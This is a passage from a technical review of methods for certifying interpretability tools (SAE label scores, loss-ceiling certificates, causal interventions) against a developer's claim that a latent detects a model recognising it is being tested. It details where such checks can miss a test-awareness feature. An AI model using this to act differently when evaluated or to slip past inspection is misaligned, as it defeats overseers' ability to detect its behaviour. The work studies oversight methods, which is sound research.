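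Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking label scores before relying on them by repeating the evaluation with new draws of examples and calculating the ICC and the overlap between the top latents. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give. They also want every report to specify the text corpus, how examples were chosen, the number of draws and the model that wrote the labels. Checking that different runs produce similar labels cannot replace this check, because the labels remained similar even when the scores changed a lot.

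### Scoring latents without labels

A label can score low because the latent responds to unrelated things or because the language model described it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these causes by testing the latent without a label. A person or a language model sees five short passages with some tokens marked and has to find the one passage on which the latent doesn't fire. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

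The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs on a small language model and were right 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly did well on the same latents (correlation 0.83) but tended to score somewhat lower than the researchers, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

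In another version of the test, all five passages activated the same latent, but one activated it much more weakly or strongly than the rest. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. So for many latents, a weak activation doesn't mean quite the same thing as a strong one. A certifier who sets a low threshold for L should test the label on activations just above that threshold.

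The method removes one source of error, but it still depends on the choice of passages. Paulo and Belrose drew the fifth passage from text that activates other latents, which seldom closely resembles the other four passages. Picking out the fifth passage also doesn't establish which pattern the other four share. If L fired only on the opening word "Answer", for example, the task would be trivial. The method is therefore useful for rejecting latents that have no clear pattern before anyone tries to label them.

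### The dispute over neuron labels

A public argument about neurons in October 2026 showed how much depends on what counts as a good label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that most neurons in language models have one main meaning, so researchers can study them directly without first training an SAE. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times.

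The change is too large to be sampling error, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Better tools probably explain part of it, but the two figures also use different standards. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 1.7% comes from the 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 wrote short labels that explained more than half of the variance in activity. To pass this 2023 standard, a label has to predict how strongly a neuron fires, so a neuron with one clear meaning could still fail. For example, a label might always predict correctly whether a neuron that is usually at zero fires, but not how strongly. If the standard deviation of the neuron's strength when firing is larger than its average strength when firing, the label explains less than half of the variance.

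The blogger thezvi made this objection to an even larger jump, from 1.7% to the roughly 90% that Cammarata estimates for the newer model Qwen3-32B, writing that the comparison was not "apples-to-apples". The 90% is for a different model and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures.

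Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires on both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long took it as proof that networks mix unrelated things, but he relabels it as a detector of pointed shapes. The new label fits some cases that the old one did not, because the neuron fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are good evidence for the label, but there are only a few of them. "Pointed shapes" is also very broad, so a certifier would want to know how many pointed objects don't make the neuron fire.

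A fair comparison would apply both standards to the old and new labels for the same 500 neurons. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), at least returns the debate to measured predictions by testing descriptions of neurons with detection and simulation, among other methods.

Even an accurate account of when a neuron fires can miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The automated label, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's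 view that neurons are more readable than people thought. It doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee that people have found everything a neuron does, even if they can make sense of some of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron separately would not reveal this.

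The number of neurons a model uses at once makes the problem harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one did (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. A developer who concluded from the labels of single neurons that a model had not recognised any test would be assuming that the model never represents a test through a combination of neurons whose labels are unrelated to testing. Label scores don't measure whether that assumption is true.

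## Certifying that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions

Someone who inspects a model through an SAE sees only what the reconstruction keeps of each activation, and label scores don't measure how much is lost. A certifier can measure part of this loss by testing predictive faithfulness, which is how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. The test needs no list of true features because it uses the unmodified model's predictions for comparison. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal built their certificate on this test.

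### The substitution and the loss

The proxy is a patched version of the model. It runs the model up to a chosen layer, encodes the activation with the SAE, keeps the 64 strongest latents and decodes them. The remaining layers then continue from the reconstruction. The original model and the proxy both predict the tokens of 32-token passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

The loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It has no upper limit, so one very bad prediction could outweigh any number of good ones, and no sample could put a ceiling on the average. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore smooth the probabilities by mixing in a uniform guess:

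p̃ = (1 − α) p + α / V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama-3-8B, and α is set to 0.5. Smoothing then raises the loss on a token with probability 0.25 from 2 bits to 3. A token with probability 1 has a smoothed loss of 1 bit, and a token with probability 0 has a smoothed loss of 17.97 bits, so all smoothed losses lie within a range Δ of 16.97 bits. Uniform guessing also gives a loss of 16.97 bits per token. The certificate covers only the smoothed loss, because the ordinary loss can still be infinite.

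### From the proxy to the model

Before the evaluation, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of separate text and list every latent that is among the 64 strongest at least once. This list is the calibration pool. They then restrict the proxy to latents in the pool and reason in two steps:

1. The model's average loss can exceed the unrestricted proxy's by no more than the average absolute gap between their losses on the same passage.
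2. The restricted and unrestricted proxies are identical on any passage whose strongest latents are all in the pool. On any other passage, their losses differ by at most Δ.

Together, these steps give

R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + g + Δu

where R is the average loss over the whole source of text, "proxy" now means the restricted one, g is the average loss gap, and u is the rate of passages with a latent outside the pool. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call u the support mismatch.

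### Allowing for sampling error

The inequality uses averages over the whole source, but a certifier only has N passages. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. For N independent measurements within a range of width Δ, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²/Δ²). Setting this equal to a permitted error probability q and solving for t gives

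t = Δ √(ln(1/q) / 2N)

There are three averages to estimate, so each gets a third of the total error probability δ. The chance that at least one estimate fails is then at most δ. For the loss gap, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a version that limits errors in both directions, which replaces 3/δ with 6/δ. The loss R(model) is therefore below the following ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ:

measured R(proxy) + measured g + Δ × measured u + 2Δ √(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ √(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

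For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages and δ at 5%, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss of the proxy | 6.206 |
| Loss gap | 0.915 |
| Uncovered passages (0.29% of 16.97) | 0.049 |
| Sampling error for the proxy's loss and the uncovered rate | 0.486 |
| Sampling error for the loss gap | 0.263 |
| Ceiling on the model's loss | 7.919 |

A ceiling above 16.97 bits would be vacuous, because a model that ignored its input and guessed uniformly would meet it. The ceiling here is 7.92 bits, so it is informative. With the same number of passages, the ceiling was 8.28 bits for GPT-2 Small, where uniform guessing gives 15.62 bits, and 7.72 bits for Gemma-2B, where it gives 17.97 bits.

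The proof requires the certifier to fix the model, SAE, layer and pool before drawing the passages, and to draw the passages independently. It covers only text from the same source as those passages. The ceilings remained informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but became vacuous on wholly random text.

### A version for all pools of the same size

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a stricter ceiling. It requires the bound on the proxy's loss to hold for every pool of the same size at once, and not only for the one they used. If the SAE has m latents and the pool has P, there are C(m, P) possible pools, where C(m, P) is the number of ways to choose P things from m. Splitting the error probability among all of them changes one of the sampling terms to

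Δ √((ln C(m, P) + ln(3/δ)) / 2N)

For layer 30, this raises the ceiling from 7.92 to 13.74 bits. The pool contains 130,700 of the 131,072 latents, so choosing a pool means choosing which 372 to leave out, and ln C(m, P) is only 2,549. At layer 4, where the pool contains 72,752 latents, ln C(m, P) is 90,050. The penalty is therefore small when the pool contains nearly every latent, so a small penalty doesn't mean that the SAE describes the text with few latents.

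The paper presents this version as a stress test and acknowledges that a pool fixed in advance doesn't need it. This version would not let a certifier choose the pool using the evaluation data, because the term for uncovered passages still assumes a pool fixed beforehand.

They nevertheless use the stricter ceiling to report how much data each model needs. GPT-2 Small needed 2,000 passages before its ceiling fell below the loss from guessing, Gemma-2B needed 3,008, and Llama-3-8B needed 5,008. They note that these figures are only descriptive, because a certifier who keeps adding data until the test passes has more than a 5% chance of error.

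The order of the models also depends on the set-up. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's earlier paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), found that Gemma-2B needed about 28,000 passages and GPT-2 Small about 55,000, and concluded that larger models are easier to certify. It used far less calibration text than their later paper, which draws no conclusion about model size because the SAEs and layers differ too.

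### Which layers pass

In Llama-3-8B, the result depends heavily on the layer. The table's floor is the ceiling without the allowance for sampling error, so more evaluation data could not lower the ceiling below it. The last column shows how often the unrestricted proxy and the model had the same most likely next token.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Loss gap | Uncovered passages | Floor | Passages needed (stricter version) | Same top prediction |
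|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | never passes | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | never passes | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | never passes | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | never passes | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 150,000 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 90,000 | 49.6% |
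| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67.0% |

Layers 4 to 16 have floors above 16.97 bits, the score for guessing, so no amount of evaluation data would let them pass with these pools. Layer 16's floor is only 0.08 bits too high, and uncovered passages add 0.88 bits to it. If more calibration text reduced the share of uncovered passages from 5.2% to below 4.7%, the floor would drop below 16.97 bits. Layer 16 could then pass even though the proxy and the model agree on the most likely token only 18% of the time.

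The large sample sizes in the table come almost entirely from the penalty for considering all pools. Layer 20 would pass with about 300 passages under the ordinary certificate, given the same measured values.

### The charge for uncovered passages

More calibration text can lower the ceiling without improving the proxy. For layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens reduced the share of passages with a latent outside the pool from 24.7% to 0.29%, and the ceiling from 12.05 to 7.92 bits. The proxy's loss stayed at about 6.21 bits throughout. The ceiling fell because the inequality assigns the greatest possible harm, 16.97 bits, to each passage with a latent outside the pool, and there were fewer such passages, though the actual harm from them was close to zero.

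In a second experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every latent that appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 18,000 latents. This left 89% of passages uncovered and raised the ceiling to 22.89 bits, which is vacuous, but the proxy's measured loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065.

A certifier could avoid the charge by using the unrestricted proxy in the inequality, because the first step is then enough. But the experiment also shows a weakness of average loss as a measure for safety work. Removing 18,000 rare latents did not noticeably change the average loss, so losing the one latent that responds when the model recognizes that it is being tested would not either.

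### How little a pass requires

Uniform guessing is a very low standard for a language model. A predictor based only on token frequencies would do better. The certificate makes the standard somewhat harder to meet by counting the damage from reconstruction twice, once in the proxy's loss and once in the loss gap, g. Llama-3-8B's own loss is 5.29 bits. If the proxy is nearly always worse than the model, its loss is about 5.29 + g, and the floor is about 5.29 + 2g plus the penalty for uncovered passages. An SAE with full coverage can therefore pass, given enough data, as long as g is below about 5.8 bits. A gap of that size more than doubles the model's loss and lowers the smoothed probability of the correct token by a factor of about 57, on a geometric average.

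Layer 20 is an example of such a pass. Its proxy gives the correct token about an eleventh of the smoothed probability that the model does, and its top prediction matches the model's only 36% of the time. On WinoGrande, a reasoning test on which guessing gets 50%, the model scores 70.5%, the layer 20 proxy 56.0% and the layer 30 proxy 61.9%. An inspector who relied on the certificate at layer 20 would be studying a reconstruction that had lost most of the model's above-chance accuracy on WinoGrande.

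The loss gap can be zero even when the predictions differ. Suppose the next word is "Tuesday". The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 20% and "Monday" 70%, while the proxy gives "Tuesday" 20% and "never" 70%. Their losses are identical because the loss depends only on the probability of the word that came next. Differences in loss on individual tokens can also cancel out within a passage, since g compares averages over 32 tokens.

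This happened on a large scale when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested random tokens in their earlier paper. Gemma-2B's loss gap was 0.50 bits on English text but only 0.14 on random tokens. They warn that the smaller gap isn't a sign of quality, and attribute it to the model and the proxy both falling back on uniform guessing. But uniform guessing would give a loss of 17.97 bits, and the proxy's loss was 18.78, close to the maximum of 18.97. Both probably gave almost all their probability to wrong tokens, though not necessarily the same ones.

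The SAE is unnecessary if the aim is only to put a ceiling on the model's loss. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model on the same 10,000 passages gives a ceiling of 5.50 bits, well below 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but reply that the direct bound contains no information about the SAE, whereas theirs tests whether the reconstruction preserves enough to certify the model through it. They use "faithfulness" only in this sense, which excludes the meaning and causal role of latents. When an SAE passes the test, they recommend it only as a "cautious interpretive lens".

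The reply is fair, but the final ceiling obscures the measured loss gap, which holds the useful information about the SAE. A reader who sees only "7.92 bits, below 16.97" can't tell whether the model is poor and the SAE excellent or the reverse. A certificate of this kind should therefore report each part separately.

### Whether the TopK rule explains the early layers

The failure of layers 4 to 16 may be due more to how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the SAEs than to the layers being early. The SAEs for Llama-3-8B were designed to keep 192 latents per token, but the researchers kept 64 so that all three models would have the same sparsity.

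*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows that when this number is changed after training, adding latents in order of strength steadily improves the reconstruction up to the training value, but going well beyond it makes the reconstruction much worse. Keeping 64 of 192 should therefore lose detail without causing a collapse, though the experiment doesn't show how much loss a particular layer of Llama can tolerate. Training with several values at once makes an SAE more flexible. The research group EleutherAI says it trained *sae llama 3.1 8b 64x* this way so that people could vary the sparsity. It mentions no such training in its description of *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, which seems to be the set that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used.

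Under the stricter version, the certificate at layer 30 needed fewer passages as the number of latents increased, from about 774,000 with 16 latents to 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report this comparison for only one layer of each model, and it doesn't include 192 latents.

Another set of SAEs suggests that 64 latents can be enough in early layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) trained SAEs on all 32 layers of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 64 latents firing per token. On text like the training data, these SAEs recovered 98.3% of the loss, where 100% means that substituting the reconstruction does not increase the loss. The standard deviation across layers was only 1.1 percentage points, too small to allow a collapse like the one at layers 4 and 8. The limit of 64 is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The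 cause could be the difference between the training and test settings, or a problem with the early-layer SAEs themselves.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a different explanation. They followed the effect of each substitution through the later layers and compared the next-token predictions read out at each layer. After a substitution at layer 4 or 8, the difference grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. After a substitution at layers 24 to 30, it started small and hardly grew. This shows where the damage increases, but not whether the number of latents caused it, because every run kept 64. Some of the results look more like a breakdown than a loss of detail. At layer 8 the proxy and the model almost never agreed, and at layer 12 the proxy's top prediction was an exclamation mark on both of the two logic puzzles.

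Rerunning layers 4 to 16 with 192 latents would largely settle the matter. Until then, the failures count against these SAEs at this setting, but they don't show that early layers are hard to certify in general. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary ceiling hardly varied between layers.

### A stricter pass mark

The same passages and the same inequality can support more useful claims. The simplest is a ceiling on the loss gap itself. For layer 30, 10,000 passages and an error probability of 5% give

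0.915 + 16.97 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 1.12 bits

This is a direct statement about the SAE, and it doesn't count the damage twice.

To check whether predictions match, a certifier should measure the share of tokens on which the proxy and the model have the same top prediction. This share lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with a range of 1. If the share were 67.0% over 10,000 independent passages, the true rate would be at least 65.8% with 95% confidence. Every layer in the table would then fall short of a 90% pass mark. The right mark depends on the use, but the certifier has to set it before seeing the results.

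Comparing only the top predictions leaves out the rest of the distribution, which may matter if the model gives similar probabilities to a cautious answer and a compliant one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions over all tokens and is zero only if they are identical. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 12.05 bits at layer 4 to 3.87 at layer 20 and 1.11 at layer 30. Like the loss, the divergence has no upper limit, but between smoothed distributions it can't exceed Δ, so the same method gives a ceiling. Smoothing with α at 0.5 also cuts the divergence by at least half, and the pass mark would have to allow for that.

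The certifier should also measure these quantities separately on the texts relevant to the developer's claim. Suppose the model recognises a test in 1% of passages, and the reconstruction ruins its predictions on all of them. Even at the maximum of 16.97 bits per passage, this adds only 0.17 bits to the average loss gap. For the developer's claim about latent L, a separate result for transcripts with signs of a test would be far more informative than a lower average over web text.

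A baseline would help set the threshold, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried a suitable one. They kept the number and strengths of the active latents but used one random permutation of the whole dictionary to assign each strength to a different latent. The loss gap rose substantially in all three models, so the reconstruction depends on which latents fire, not just how many. They add that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling, so even a strict test of predictions doesn't check the labels. Showing that a single latent causes a behaviour requires interventions on that latent.

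### Proofs built from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees that do depend on understanding how a model works. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They inspected the weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each model.

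There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check every one. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without an explanation of how the model works. A shorter proof treats attention and copying separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order. It guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy and takes about 4 million times fewer operations. An even shorter proof that relies more heavily on the explanation guarantees about 70%.

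The guarantee weakens because the proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. An accurate explanation leaves out little, so the guarantee stays high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, with a tight bound as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity. The SAE certificate can't grade explanations this way, because its ceiling doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the latents.

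Compact proofs also offer more certainty, because they cover every possible input and so have no sampling error. But so far they work only on very small models, and even there the worst-case assumptions can make them useless. When Gross and colleagues used a cruder bound on the unexplained part, one of their accuracy guarantees dropped from 63% to 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from guessing. They identify the accumulation of such errors from one component to the next as a central obstacle. It would be a serious one for SAEs, which leave part of every activation unexplained. A proof that used SAEs at several layers would have to assume the worst about each remainder, whereas Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal can measure the remainder's actual effect on the passages they sample.

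## Certifying that a feature causes what it is said to cause

To test whether a latent affects a model's behaviour, a certifier has to change the latent while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The developer in our example needs this evidence to claim that the model uses what latent L detects to produce its output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request in a transcript that contains signs of a test. An intervention on L has four steps:

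1. Run the model normally and record how strongly it favours refusing. A convenient measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of refusing and complying.
2. Run the model again up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation to get L's value, z.
3. Replace z with a new value z′ and put the edited activation back.
4. Let the remaining layers continue, and compare the new log-odds with the old.

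The new value determines what the result can show. Setting L to zero (ablation) tests whether the refusal depends on L in this transcript. Raising L's value (steering) tests whether L can produce a refusal. The certifier can also replace L's value with the one it had on another transcript (patching), such as the same request without signs of a test. Patching uses a value of L that really occurs, but the edited activation as a whole may still be one that the model never produces.

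### Keeping the reconstruction error

The obvious way to make the edit, decoding the changed latents and passing the result on, also discards the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, for example, substituting the reconstruction changed the loss by 3.45 bits on average, which could easily hide the effect of one latent.

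The remedy that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe is to add the error back after decoding. If x̂′ is the activation decoded from the changed latents, the edited activation is

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + Σ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) dᵢ

For L alone, this means adding (z′ − z) times the direction that L writes. If z′ equals z, the model runs exactly as before.

In the two-dimensional example with French at 2 and test at 1, the activation is (1.5, −0.87) and the SAE reconstructs it as (1.5, 0), leaving an error of (0, −0.87). If the certifier drops this error, later layers receive a different activation even before anyone edits a latent. Removing the French latent gives (0, −0.87) if the certifier keeps the error and (0, 0) if the certifier drops it.

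In the same example, the test latent is inactive, so removing it changes nothing, even though the second coordinate comes entirely from the test feature. An error-preserving edit leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to capture, so removing a latent can have no effect even if the model uses the feature.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest controls for other explanations of an effect. For example, the certifier can add a random direction of the same length to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The certifier can also measure effects on unrelated behaviour.

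### Turning an average effect into a claim

One intervention on one transcript shows little, so researchers usually report an average over many. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives such averages an error bound. The certifier first declares three things:

- **A population of inputs, D**, such as transcripts from a named source.
- **A population of interventions, Π**, which is a rule for choosing edits at random, including which transcript supplies the new value.
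- **A score, Y**, between 0 and 1 for each test.

The certificate then concerns θ, the average of Y over D and Π. The framework covers claims that a simplified model behaves like the original under matching interventions, as well as claims that a component affects behaviour. For the second kind, Asiaee uses the share of a behaviour that a swap restores:

recovery = (log-odds after the swap − log-odds without test signs) / (log-odds with test signs − log-odds without test signs)

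If the log-odds of refusing are 3 in a transcript with signs of a test and −1 in one without them, and swapping L's value from the first transcript into the second raises the second's log-odds to 1, recovery is 2/4, or 0.5.

Asiaee clips recovery to between 0 and 1 to keep the score bounded. This can make a useless latent look useful. Suppose a swap moves recovery up by 0.2 half the time and down by 0.2 the other half. Its true average effect is zero, but its average score is 0.1. The framework allows a certifier to guard against this by testing a control latent on the same transcripts and certifying the difference between the two scores.

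For n independent tests and an error probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

|measured average − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

A margin of ε therefore requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). At 95% confidence, that is 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 and 18,445 for a margin of 0.01. These numbers apply to a single latent chosen in advance. If a team tests all 16,384 latents of an SAE and reports the best, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement for a margin of 0.05 to 2,679 tests per latent. Choosing L on one set of transcripts and testing it alone on another takes far fewer tests.

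### Checking the results while the tests run

The formula assumes that the certifier fixes n before looking at any results. People often check results as they come in and stop when the answer looks good, which raises the chance of error above the stated level.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The certifier can then stop at any time and for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version allows the nth interval an error probability of

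δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's formula gives the width. Being able to check at any time costs a lot of extra tests:

| Margin at 95% confidence | Sample size fixed in advance | Checking after every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,172 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | about 139,400 |

Asiaee's other version needs far fewer scores when they vary little. It tests each candidate average m with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score Yₜ multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m), where λₜ is a bet between −½ and ½ chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so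 the certifier rules out m once the money reaches 20.

To certify an average score of at least 0.90, the gambler bets against m = 0.90. If every test scores 1, the gambler's money grows by at most 5% per test, so it takes at least 62 tests to reach 20 times the starting amount. On a comparison that never failed, Asiaee's program took 64 tests, slightly more than the minimum because it starts with small bets. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality took 889.

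### Searching for failures without changing the claim

Once some tests fail, a certifier may want to try more interventions of the same kind. But an average that contains extra failures no longer estimates θ. Asiaee's solution is to draw a share α of the interventions from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from Π. Each score then gets the weight

w = Π(I) / q(I)

where Π(I) is the probability of intervention I under the declared rule and q(I) its probability under the mixture.

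Suppose 10% of the declared swaps take L's value from a transcript that involves tools, and half of these fail, compared with 2% of other swaps. The true failure rate is 6.8%. If the certifier sets α to 0.3 and uses that share only for tool transcripts, 37% of the tests involve tools, and the unweighted failure rate is about 20%. Weighting each tool test by 0.10/0.37 and every other test by 0.90/0.63 brings the expected rate back to 6.8%.

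The certifier may use all past results to choose the next distribution, but not the score of the test in progress. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps the error bound finite. In the simple version, the interval is also wider by that factor, which makes it 43% wider when α is 0.3.

The search did not clearly reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. To certify that one simplified network's score was below 0.70, a search that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To certify that another network's score was above 0.90, it needed 3,800, compared with 1,217. There were only five runs of each, and the search might do better when failures are rarer. For now, its main advantage is that a certifier can look for failures without invalidating the average.

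### Results on handwritten digits and GPT-2

Asiaee has tested the framework on a small network that recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on GPT-2 Small, but not on SAE latents. The simplified digit networks kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit's value between them with probability 0.1, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit.

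GPT-2's task was to complete sentences about Mary and John. The tests restored selected attention heads, which move information between tokens, to their values on an undisturbed prompt.

| Explanation | Estimate | Certified as at least | Tests (Hoeffding) | Tests (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, least variable units removed | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digits, least variable units removed | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
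| Digits, units merged | 0.984 | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| GPT-2, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.90 | over 2,000 | 110 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 357 |

Running a few hundred tests is practical even on a large model, so the number of tests needed is no longer a good reason to leave out the interval. But a high certified recovery doesn't show that an explanation is complete, since three heads scored almost as well as thirteen.

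The results also depend heavily on the declared interventions. When Asiaee raised the swap probability from 0.1 to 0.5, agreement fell from 0.990 to 0.689 for the network without its least variable units, and from 0.984 to 0.559 for the one with merged units. Both sets of figures are correct for their own Π, so a developer who reported only the mild swaps would have a valid certificate that didn't cover larger changes. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions. He also says that the framework reliably estimates a declared quantity but can't establish that this quantity captures the mechanism of interest.

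### An edit that opens an unused route

A swap can succeed through a route that the unmodified model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x into hidden units h₁ and h₃ and leaves a third, h₂, at zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher tries to make the network treat an input of 1 as 5.

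| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swap along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swap along h₁ and h₂ combined | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap has exactly the intended effect but leaves h₃ unchanged. It works because the combined direction reads the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and writes it into h₂, which is normally dormant. Testing more inputs would not reveal the problem, because the swap succeeds on all of them. A certificate could therefore report perfect recovery with a very narrow interval.

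Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They searched once in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and once in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds in favour of the correct name. At 100%, the model favours neither name on average.

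| Swap | Reduction in log-odds | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the relevant heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

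Most of the first direction's effect depends on a part that later layers can't read, and swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so such a direction doesn't have to reflect anything the layer has learned.

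Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the unreadable part can also reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the removal reduces the effect of a swap along h₃ by 80%, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. It reduces the misleading direction's effect by only 60%, so a certifier using this check would favour the wrong direction. This result depends on leaving what remains of each direction at its reduced length. If the certifier rescales it to length one, as swapping along a direction normally requires, the two directions become identical and both give 5. Either way, the check can't identify the real route in this network.

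Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure, and they object to using the word "illusion" for what they see as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the first point. They argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently shifts the log-odds by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

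Swapping the whole MLP layer gives stronger evidence because it doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. It shows that the layer as a whole doesn't pass on the order of the names. The layer could still contain two signals that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, since they would expect to find such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

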